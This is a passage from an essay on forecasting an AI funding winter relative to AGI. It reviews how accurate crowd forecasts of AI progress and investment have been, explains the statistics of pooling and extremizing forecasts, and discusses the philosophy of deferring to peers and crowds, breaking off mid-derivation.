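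Forecasts for 2025 were better. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and the result was 80.9%. They underestimated the scores on computer use, where they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

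The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still seems too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is some reason to move the panel's date for AGI earlier. Halving the 24 years to 2050, for example, would lower the race formula's result from 50% to 33%.

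But the size of that correction is a guess, because forecasters who misjudge progress on benchmarks may not make the same error about AGI. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires. It cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose disagreement with forecasters who expect AGI sooner is partly about how much benchmarks measure.

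There is also some evidence that crowds expect too much. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved clearly. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth in computing power and in the number of papers. These errors cancelled out, so the 69 questions taken together showed no bias.

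The crowd was not very accurate either. Prieto scored the forecasts on a scale where zero is no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Despite prize money, the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. About 70% of them scored above zero. Forecasts by top forecasters and AI safety experts on an earlier set of questions averaged 1.77, although only 11 of its numerical questions had resolved.

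In 2023, Metaculus disputed a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance. Their Brier score was 0.207, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who put 54.5% on the right answer every time would also score 0.207. Metaculus was right that its crowd did better than guessing, but the crowd's yes-or-no forecasts about AI deserve less trust than those about most other subjects.

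### The record on money

The winter question needs a crowd that can forecast funding, and especially large falls in funding. The record here is very short.

In January 2023 a forecasting workshop put a question to the public on Good Judgment Open, *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed $300 billion* (2023). It drew 81 forecasters, about half as many as the site's older questions usually get. The crowd's final forecast was 24%, and the answer was No, which gave a Brier score of 0.057. That good score is less impressive because the question closed after the year had ended. Stanford later put the total at about $189 billion, so the crowd was still giving about a one-in-four chance to investment reaching a threshold almost 60% higher. Some forecasters may not have returned to update their answers.

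The Metaculus investment question covered 2023, so it could provide another test, but scoring the crowd would require the forecasts made before the result came out. The $168.2 billion that the site now shows for 2023 seems to be the result rather than the forecast, because $189 billion converts to that amount in 2021 dollars. The only other Metaculus result is the single one from its AI winter index.

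On Prieto's economic questions, such as the market value of technology companies, the crowd's forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference could have been chance. Across all his questions, when the crowd's forecast was too high, it was usually far too high. The result fell in the lowest tenth of the crowd's distribution more often than anywhere else below the median. If the crowd were well calibrated, only one in five of the results below the median would be that low. If the same is true of funding, crowds may give too little probability to a collapse. But the finding comes from a small number of questions, most of which were not about money.

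Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have raised their forecast to at most $19 billion. The main reason for the error was that revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

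Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) put the same question to a separate crowd. In March 2025, its nine forecasters had a median estimate of $17.5 billion and gave a 25% chance of a total above $28.3 billion. By August, with 13 forecasters, the estimate had reached $29.9 billion, very close to the result. This small crowd raised its estimate after revenue had grown, but did not predict the growth nine months ahead.

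These errors don't suggest a simple correction, because crowds overestimated the chance of very high investment in 2023 but underestimated revenue in 2025. Raising every revenue forecast in response to the 2025 error would have been wrong for OpenAI, whose revenue fell short of its internal target in November 2026.

Crowds have a useful record for estimating the AGI hazard but almost none for the winter hazard, because no crowd has forecast a large, lasting fall in AI investment and then seen one happen. The last undisputed winter began in 1987, long before any of these sites existed. The downturn of 2022 and 2023 could have been a partial test, but the Good Judgment Open question covered only whether investment would be very high.

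### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could fill some of these gaps, because anyone can ask them the model question itself. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems compete with its professional forecasters. Longterm Wiki's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* reports on the second quarter of 2025, when 54 teams and individuals entered systems in a tournament with 348 questions. The professionals were more accurate, and if both groups were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 tournaments. Combining several AI forecasts improved the results.

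The Forecasting Research Institute runs a second comparison, ForecastBench, which tests language models against the public and superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki, it began in September 2024 and opened to outside entries after an update in October 2025. At that time the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around the end of 2026.

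Both results are for models that companies have since replaced several times, so the results probably understate what AI systems could do in late 2026. In June 2026, 185 Metaculus forecasters gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. That figure is itself a crowd's forecast about AI and does not show that an AI system has already beaten such a team.

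Even a system that beats professionals may be no better than they are at forecasting a winter. The Metaculus tournament is quarterly, which favours questions that resolve soon. Reading the news quickly and widely is a large advantage on such questions, but the model question may stay open for 74 years. Asking one AI model a hundred times would also not be equivalent to asking a hundred forecasters, because every answer would draw on the same training data, including any mistakes in the popular histories of past winters.

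A forecaster can still test an AI system on questions closer to the subject. For example, they could ask it for the probability that Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta will announce a lower budget for 2027, that CoreWeave will default by the end of the year, or that venture funding for AI will fall again next quarter. A few dozen such forecasts, recorded in advance and scored over 2027, would give the system a more informative record on AI funding than any human crowd has now.

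## Judging when an average of forecasts deserves trust

Crowds have made large errors in forecasting AI progress, but an average of forecasts can still be more accurate than most of its contributors. This happens when their errors differ enough to cancel out, and a forecaster can partly check whether they do before relying on the average.

### Why an average beats its typical member

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at an English livestock show in which visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected several errors in the published figures. The 787 usable guesses had a mean of 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's dressed weight, and a median of 1,208. Their standard deviation was about 62 pounds, so visitors were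 typically wrong by tens of pounds. One visitor guessed the exact weight, but nobody could have known beforehand which visitor that would be.

The mean did well because high guesses cancelled out low ones. Probabilities can cancel out in the same way. Let y be the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), pᵢ each person's forecast and c the average forecast. Then

(c − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − c)².

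The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the second is the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. The equation follows from writing each person's error as (pᵢ − c) + (c − y), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from an average add up to zero.

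Suppose three people give another AI winter probabilities of 10%, 30% and 70%, and no winter comes. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.197. Their average forecast is 36.7%, which has a squared error of 0.134. The difference, 0.062 when calculated from the unrounded errors, is the variance of the three forecasts. If a winter does come, the average of their squared errors is 0.463 and the squared error of their average forecast is 0.401, so the difference is the same.

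The crowd therefore always scores at least as well as its members do on average, but it doesn't always beat most of them. If no winter comes, the people at 10% and 30% both score better than the crowd. An average gains its advantage over many questions, because the people who beat it on one question often do badly on the next. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 people online. On a single question, the crowd's answer was on average more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over the 20 questions on a subject, the crowd beat about 85% of individuals. The winter question will resolve only once, so the 65% figure is more relevant, although few of the experiment's questions were about the future.

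Disagreement alone doesn't make a crowd more accurate. If a fourth person gives a winter a 95% chance and none comes, the variance rises from 0.062 to 0.110, but the average individual error rises from 0.197 to 0.373, so the crowd's error almost doubles, to 0.263. A new member improves the crowd by knowing something the others don't or by making different mistakes.

### Errors that everyone shares

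The identity describes a question after its answer is known. A forecaster who consults a crowd beforehand needs to know how far off the average is likely to be. Suppose each person's error has variance s² and averages zero over many questions, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n forecasts adds up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divides by n², which gives

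s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding forecasters reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts still has 50.5% of one forecaster's error variance.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 10 people | Variance left with 100 people | Variance left with 1,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.06% |
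| 0.1 | 19% | 10.9% | 10.05% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50.03% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90.1% | 90.01% |

If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of r with one another, the average of their forecasts is no more accurate than the average of 1/r independent forecasters, however many people take part. At a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast of the roughly 1,800 people who forecast weakly general AI on Metaculus would be about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters.

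Diversifying a crowd of forecasters improves their average more than adding more people. If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is 50.5% of a single forecaster's. Doubling the crowd lowers that only to 50.25%. Replacing half of the original 100 with people from another field, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but only 0.1 with the rest, lowers it to 30.5%.

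The formula assumes that errors average out to zero. If everyone tends to err in the same direction, averaging does not remove that bias. The superforecasters of 2022 gave low probabilities to all four of the AI results mentioned earlier, and adding a thousand people who thought as they did would not have corrected the average.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured these effects in the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The paper separated noise, which is random error, from bias and lack of information. Thirty days before a question resolved, averaging the probabilities of untrained volunteers reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost information, which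 worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net improvement of 0.05. Increasing the crowd from five people to 75 added little.

Forecasters of an AI winter probably share many errors. They learn from the same two historical winters, often through the same secondary accounts, and they read the same charts from METR and Stanford. Nobody can measure how correlated their errors are on the winter question, because it has no outcome yet. The best available substitute is to check whether the same people erred in the same direction on other questions about AI and its funding.

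### Pooling the same forecasts in different ways

A forecaster who has everyone's individual answers can choose how to combine them. One option is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the nth root of the product of the n odds. Taking it is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. For forecasts of 10%, 30% and 70%, the odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 7/3. Their product is 1/9, and its cube root is 0.481, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%.

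| Pooling rule | Forecasts of 10%, 30% and 70% | Forecasts of 1%, 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.7% | 33.7% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 17.8% |

The rules give similar results when forecasts are moderate but can differ widely when some are extreme. Lowering one answer from 10% to 1% reduces the mean by three points and the geometric mean by almost 15, while the median does not change. The geometric mean is the best choice if the person at 1% has strong evidence, such as knowledge of binding contracts that would keep investment high. It is a bad choice if they picked 1% carelessly. A single answer of 0% would also make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were. Satopää and colleagues avoided this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%.

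The mean has a different fault. Random error pulls it towards 50%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a careless forecaster can be at most one point too high but could be 50 points too low. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging on an unbounded scale similar to log-odds corrected this almost entirely. They recommend it over discarding the highest and lowest answers, because nobody can tell in advance how many to discard.

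Most forecasts of another AI winter probably lie between 5% and 70%, so the choice of averaging rule matters less than the errors the forecasters share. A large gap between the median and the geometric mean is still useful, because it shows that a few people hold extreme views whose reasons are worth reading.

### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their probability of a winter to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so someone who knew all three would have odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. But the mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds all give 60%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally that a weighted average of forecasts doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information.

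Extremizing tries to correct for this by moving the pooled forecast further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. In the example, a = 3 turns 60% into 77%. If the three people had all read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the right value would be a = 1, which changes nothing.

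One of the two reasons in the title is that random error pulls the mean forecast towards 50%, but not the median. The other is that sensible people give cautious forecasts when they know they are missing information. Each forecaster may be well calibrated, but the group knows more than any member, so its average is too cautious.

Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions from the Good Judgment Project's first year and grouped the forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question.

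| Forecasters | Pooling rule | Best value of a | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

The less expert group needed more extremizing, as the theory predicts for people missing more information. After the correction, their mean scored better than the experts' mean. The improvements are slightly overstated because Baron and colleagues chose the extremizing parameter, *a*, using the same questions they scored. But Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also found that a formula with one adjustable number beat several common methods on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people.

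Extremizing can also make forecasts worse. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were already too extreme. Extremizing also works less well when forecasters share information. Satopää and colleagues tested a more elaborate method that treats part of the disagreement among forecasters as a sign that they have separate evidence, and extremizes accordingly. It was the most accurate statistical method overall, but it did worse than simple averaging on the unbounded scale when nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team. Teammates had already exchanged their evidence, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise.

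Extremizing the winter forecast also requires choosing a probability to move it away from. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains that, strictly, this should be the probability people held before they saw their separate evidence. Using 50% is only a convention, and the choice can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast. For example, the three forecasts pool to 32.5%, and the correction might double that figure's distance in log-odds from the starting probability. If people started at 50%, the result is 19%. If they started at 20%, which is what the historical record gives with AGI six years away, the result is 48%.

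Most of what forecasters don't know about a future AI winter is unknown to everyone, because the decisions that would cause it haven't been made yet. Baron and colleagues expect questions with more of this irreducible uncertainty to need less extremizing. A forecaster should therefore extremize a pooled winter forecast only if its contributors worked separately and had visibly different evidence.

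### Seeing other people's answers first

Forecasters who can see one another's answers may copy them. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each new person ignores their own evidence and repeats what earlier people said.

A simple model shows how sensible people can end up doing this. Suppose people say in turn whether they expect a winter, and each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. If the first two both say yes, the third has reason to say yes whatever their own evidence suggests, because two favourable pieces outweigh one unfavourable piece. The third answer therefore reveals nothing about the third person's evidence, and everyone after them is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next pair starts afresh. A pair is right together 49% of the time and wrong together 9% of the time, so the crowd eventually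 settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 16%. Adding people doesn't lower that probability, but if 101 people voted secretly, each on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 polls.

Forecasters on forecasting sites give probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or no, so complete cascades should be rare there, but partial copying is harder to avoid. Simoiu and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, who asked people factual questions, showed them others' answers and let them revise their own. The answers moved closer together, but the group became no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that such a crowd can appear to agree on a value that is far from the truth. In the error identity, the variance falls, but the average individual error doesn't fall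 enough to make up for it.

In an experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, showing people the crowd's answer so far made the crowd's final answer less accurate. Showing them the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference.

The most useful evidence for forecasters comes from Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict companies' quarterly earnings. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) first examined 38,115 forecasts and found that people who looked at others' forecasts were more accurate themselves but made the consensus less accurate. People with little information of their own might have been more likely to look, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. They hid other users' forecasts from some randomly chosen people and compared each with someone who forecast at about the same time and could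 see them.

For 62 of 103 earnings announcements, the consensus of people who couldn't see others' forecasts was more accurate than that of people who could. Da and Huang report a probability below one in 10,000 that this happened by chance, but if each announcement were a fair coin toss, 62 or more wins would occur about once in 40 attempts. Their pilot with 13 companies also supports the finding. In it, people could revise their forecasts after seeing the others. The original consensus was more accurate for ten companies and the revised one for two, with one tie. Individual errors usually fell after the revision, but the forecasts also became less varied.

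Estimize began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the change. The gain was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, and for them it could have been chance.

The size of the errors matters as much as the number of wins. For Goldman Sachs, the hidden consensus missed by $1.668 a share and the revised one by $1.681. Hiding forecasts removed only about a cent of error, and nearly all the forecasters must have shared the rest. They could all see Wall Street's own forecast throughout. Hiding the running total in a poll about AI winters would likewise prevent some copying, but the respondents would still have spent years reading the same commentators.

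Well-known forecasters may add to the problem. Da and Huang found that the Estimize users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but that the consensus moved towards them and their early errors tended to persist.

Discussion can also improve a group's estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people estimated quantities with no upper limit. Groups tended to improve after communicating if their first answers included a few enormous overestimates, because the people who gave those answers moved towards the others or lost influence. Communication more often made a group worse if its first answers were spread evenly around the middle. By analogy, discussion might improve a crowd's forecasts of the year AGI arrives or of investment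 in dollars, where a few answers can be huge. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so discussion has less to correct in them.

The November 2020 poll had the same weakness as Estimize's original page, because voters could see other people's answers before choosing their own. Even someone who recovered the vote totals couldn't tell how many answers were independent.

### Checks to make before relying on a crowd

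The number of forecasters is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that their average is reliable. An average of ten people from several fields may be more reliable than an average of a thousand subscribers to one newsletter. A varied group forecasting an AI winter would include data-centre lenders, AI developers, corporate buyers and historians of technology, because each would notice a different cause.

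Everyone also has to be forecasting the same event. If the 10% in the example was for a two-year halving of investment, and the 70% was for a period that people call an AI winter, the average of 36.7% isn't a forecast of either event. The forecasters' errors don't cancel because they concern different outcomes, even though the disagreement looks like useful variety. Vague wording is therefore worse for an aggregate than for a single forecaster, who knows which event they meant.

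The age of the forecasts matters because one average can mix answers from before and after important news. A site's figure may carry today's date even if most of its contributors last answered in the spring. In the analysis by Baron and colleagues, a forecast lost 40% of its weight each day, so after five days it had 8% of its original weight. Their questions stayed open for an average of 56 days, and forecasts about the next few decades can lose weight much more slowly. But any forecast of an AI winter from before October 2026 does not reflect the sell-off or Anthropic's flotation.

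*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found that rewarding people for their own accuracy led them to conform more, which made the group's answers worse. A person who moves towards the average often improves their own score, but the crowd then loses what only that person knew. Estimize's points system discourages copying by awarding more points for beating Wall Street by a wide margin, although it also penalises bold errors heavily. Its users relied more on their private information than a strict calculation would justify, which made them less accurate individually but helped the consensus.

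Money is a weak incentive on questions that take years to resolve. Suppose a market has one contract that pays $1 in ten years if there has been a winter, and another that pays $1 if there hasn't. A trader who gives a winter a 15% chance expects 85 cents from the second contract. At 5% interest, 85 cents in ten years is worth 52 cents today, so the trader will buy the contract only below that price. The first contract is likewise worth 9 cents to them. The market's probability of a winter could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 48% without giving this trader a reason to correct it, unless the platform paid interest on their stake.

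Feedback is also missing on long-range questions. The Good Judgment Project could pick out the best 2% of its forecasters each year, and give more weight to people with good records, because hundreds of questions had resolved. Satopää and colleagues analysed only questions that were open for 180 days or less, and only forecasts made at most 60 days before the answer. Their results on pooling rules may not hold for a winter that could be decades away, about which the crowd may have no special information to combine.

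The table applies the checks to four of the crowds that bear on the winter question.

| Crowd | Who took part | Latest forecast | When they find out | Match with the model question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | 235 traders, with little money at stake | June 2026 | Within weeks | Poor: depends partly on share prices |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 1,900 people | October 2026 | Perhaps around 2030 | Covers AGI only, with different tests |
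| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Perhaps around 2050 | Covers AGI only, with a stricter standard |
| November 2020 poll, AI winter | Forum readers, number unknown | November 2020 | Possibly never | Fairly close, but based on what people call the period |

The poll's wording is closest to the question, but the poll fails nearly every other check. The Metaculus crowd is recent and large, but its members can usually see the current median before they answer. None of these crowds deserves much trust on whether a winter comes before AGI. The Metaculus crowd deserves some trust on the hazard rate for AGI, after a correction for how it defines AGI.

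A forecaster who wants a better crowd could recruit thirty people from five or six fields. That would be enough, because adding more people wouldn't remove the errors they share. Each person would receive the exact wording of the model question and privately give a probability, their main reason, and a median date for AGI. The forecaster would save these answers before circulating the reasons and letting everyone revise. The original probabilities are likely to give a better average than the revised ones, though the revised answers might be better for the AGI dates.

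The same people could also answer the short-term funding questions suggested earlier for testing AI systems. Their scores would show whether they tend to err in the same direction. The organiser could then ask them the winter question again after the four largest spenders report results in early 2027.

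## Deciding how far to move towards the aggregate

A forecaster who finds an average worth consulting still has to decide how far to move towards it. Philosophers have argued about a simpler version of this decision, in which two people with the same evidence and ability disagree.

### Disagreeing with an equal

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, that you should give an epistemic peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Someone is your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about it. You have to judge this without relying on your reasoning about the question, because otherwise you could decide that someone isn't your peer just because they disagree with you.

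In Elga's main argument, you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and independently say which horse won each one. Suppose you start out thinking that your friend is as good a judge as you, but whenever you disagree, you remain 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had told you the result of a single race. Elga considers this absurd. By the same reasoning, disagreeing with a crowd on twenty unresolved questions about AI does not show that you forecast better than the crowd.

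Elga argues that the equal weight view can handle an apparent counterexample. Two friends work out their shares of a modest dinner, and one gets $28 and the other $280. Surely the first shouldn't treat the two answers as equally likely. Elga replies that, on this view, your confidence should depend on how likely you thought you were, before doing the sum, to be right in that kind of disagreement. You would already have expected an answer that struck you as crazy to be wrong, so the first friend can favor $28.

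Equal weight is harder to define for probabilities. Jehle and Fitelson argue in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) that the most obvious versions are untenable, and Elga himself denies that the view always calls for averaging. A forecaster who does average has to choose a scale, and log-odds is a sensible one.

Critics also object that the view would leave people without convictions, since someone clever disagrees with them about almost everything. Elga answers that real disputes are tied to other disputes. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and doesn't have to move halfway towards Beth's view.

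A drawback of this answer is that people will defer mostly to those who already agree with them. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 will think that a crowd expecting it in 2050 has misjudged chips, software and investment as well, and will see little reason to listen to it about winters. Forecasters are better placed than Ann, because some of the related questions have been settled. Both sides can agree that the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, whatever they think about AGI.

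### The case for deferring almost completely

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) recommends more deference than most defenders of deference do. Lewis thinks your own conviction should count "no more heavily" than any one peer's, however many peers there are. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees and has heard all his reasons, is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying them. He should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would make smaller errors than if he always favoured Adam or always favoured Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

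Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already reflects what he knows about oak leaves, so averaging it with Beatrice's view doesn't waste that knowledge. If Adam then raises the average because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

When the other side knows more, Lewis recommends moving most or all of the way. A person with a sundial who can see an atomic clock should read the clock. His test for people who think they have found a fault in the experts is to ask, "How are you better?" Economists may be politically biased, for example, but an amateur may have the same bias and less knowledge.

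Some dissenters think they have evidence that the experts lack. Lewis suggests that they predict what the experts would believe after seeing it, then publish it and check the prediction. For example, a forecaster who discovers that the familiar story of the 1984 panel is wrong could post the transcript and see whether other people change their winter forecasts. If those forecasts hardly change, the discovery probably matters less than the forecaster thought.

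Brian Weatherson points out that many able philosophers reject the equal weight view, so someone who accepts it should apparently become less sure of it. Lewis admits that views like his are in a minority among epistemologists, and he exempts modesty from its own rule, which he concedes is inelegant. He also suspects that many opponents are defending a person's right to hold firm, and would not claim that doing so makes people more accurate. Forecasters care about accuracy, so they can test whether deferring helps by scoring their forecasts.

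### What becomes of the evidence

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same material, and the first gives a hypothesis a probability of 80% while the second gives it 20%. Under the equal weight view both should move 30 points, to 50%, even if the first person badly misread the material and the second correctly read it as supporting 20%.

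Under the equal weight view, two people can also reach a reasonable belief by averaging two mistaken ones. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other 90%. They meet and settle on 80%, and by this view they now believe what they should, although neither has a good reason for such a high number. Two forecasters who both learned about AI winters from the same faulty account could reassure each other in this way.

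Kelly thinks that both the evidence and other people's opinions count, and that how much each counts depends on the case. He imagines a mathematician who has correctly proved a conjecture, but whose colleagues, working independently, all declare the proof unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is right.

Defenders of equal weight can reply that Kelly's advice is hard to follow. Someone who misread the evidence feels just as sure as someone who read it properly, so both will hold firm if told to do so when they are right. But his objection does show that forecasters should check the facts they disagree about before averaging. If a crowd gives a winter a 20% chance and a forecaster gives it 70%, they may disagree about a fact that someone can look up, such as whether the largest companies have cut their budgets. Checking it improves the forecast more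 than splitting the difference would, and the forecaster can then average over whatever disagreement remains.

### Crowds with no reason to be right

A critic of modesty who works on AI and decision theory argued in a 2017 book that the reliability of a consensus depends on who gains by correcting it. Anyone who spots a 1% error in the price of a large company's shares can make a fortune, and their trades remove the error. The critic therefore defers completely to the market on short-term share prices. At the Bank of Japan, by contrast, one committee set policy, and its members earned no bonus when the economy grew. An outsider who thought the policy was too tight could not change it or profit from knowing better, so a costly mistake could persist for years.

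The Bank then changed course and printed a lot of money, and the Japanese economy grew by 2.3%. This is only one case, and a favourable one, because Nobel-winning economists had made the same criticism. The critic also admits to backing mistaken theories about obesity and losing money betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

By this standard, forecasters should defer heavily to the market's valuation of Nvidia's profits, but much less to any published probability of an AI winter, because traders gain little by correcting it.

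Lewis's question still applies, however. Crowds forecast worse when accuracy isn't rewarded, but a lone forecaster usually isn't rewarded for it either. Lewis compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still fail more often than not. Such people can be very useful to listen to even if they are wrong on a given occasion. A poor crowd is a reason for wider uncertainty, but it is a reason to trust yourself more only if you have some advantage the crowd lacks.

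The critic also objects that modesty requires people to ignore what they know about themselves. Some people who think they are awake are dreaming, but someone who is awake has more evidence than that statistic. Likewise, a forecaster who has read the transcripts, company accounts and critiques of the usual history knows more about their own reliability than that they are one of many people with an opinion. They should use this information, provided they would give the same credit to a stranger with the same preparation.

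### Choosing whom to defer to

Anyone who defers to experts has to choose which ones, and different experts may disagree. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who asks whether explosives will soon become thousands of times more powerful. Specialists in explosives would have said no, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. For a question about AI winters, the candidates include AI researchers, investors, historians of technology and people with good forecasting records.

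To choose which group to defer to, Lewis suggests checking whether one group changes its mind after talking to the other, or whether a third party has heard both and decided between them. For example, the US government listened to the physicists in the 1940s and paid for the atomic bomb. Lenders might be that third party for AI funding, since they hear from developers and sceptical analysts before setting an interest rate. But Lewis concedes that choosing the right group can require so much judgement about the subject that little of the original modesty remains.

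One of his compromises suits the winter question well. Forecasters can work out for themselves how the considerations fit together, and defer to others on how large each one is. The race formula makes this easy because the odds that a winter comes first are the winter hazard divided by the AGI hazard. In log-odds,

log-odds of winter first = ln(winter hazard) − ln(AGI hazard).

A forecaster can therefore defer heavily to a large crowd on the second term, where good crowds exist, and hardly at all on the first, where they don't. The forecaster then doesn't need to find a crowd that has answered the whole question.

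### What people do with advice

Elga says that most people defer less than his view requires, and experiments support him. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. They typically moved only about 30% of the way towards the other person's estimate. One explanation is that people can recall the reasons only for their own answer.

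Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) found that this average combined different habits. Many people kept their own answer unchanged, while others moved about halfway towards the other person's. They would generally have been more accurate if they had averaged the two answers more often. People seem to choose one answer instead of combining them, and they tend to choose their own.

Most participants in such experiments see one adviser at a time. A crowd's average usually deserves more weight than a single adviser, so someone who moves only 30% of the way towards the average is probably making a larger mistake than someone who moves 30% of the way towards one adviser. People can also defer too much, as on Estimize, where those who could see the running consensus drifted towards it.

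### How often individuals beat the crowd

A forecaster who regularly beats the aggregate might be entitled not to defer to it. In an online debate about modesty, one participant summarised the results of Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, including the Good Judgment Project, as showing that careful aggregates did better than almost every individual, and that the few people who beat them were nearly always lucky and could not do it again. Another participant replied that superforecasters outperform ordinary forecasters year after year, although not the aggregate. These claims are compatible because some people are more skilled at forecasting than others, but a good average already includes their forecasts.

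In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, the crowd beat about 85% of individuals over 20 questions. Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled forecasters each have the remaining 15% chance of beating the crowd in any season. By luck, 150 would beat it in the first season, about 23 would do so twice running, and three would do so three times. One good season is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is better than the crowd, and three are impressive only if the forecaster wasn't picked out afterwards from a large field.

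### Calculating the weight

Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, which we trust because its colour reliably tracks acidity. We should likewise trust an opinion to the extent that it tracks the truth. This suggests averaging a forecaster's estimate with the crowd's, giving more weight to whichever tends to have smaller errors.

The error of a forecast here is the distance, in log-odds, between it and the best forecast anyone could make from the available evidence. Let s be the typical size of the forecaster's own error, c the typical size of the crowd's error, and r the correlation between the two, and assume that both errors average zero. If the forecaster puts weight w on the crowd and 1 − w on their own view, the variance of the combined error is

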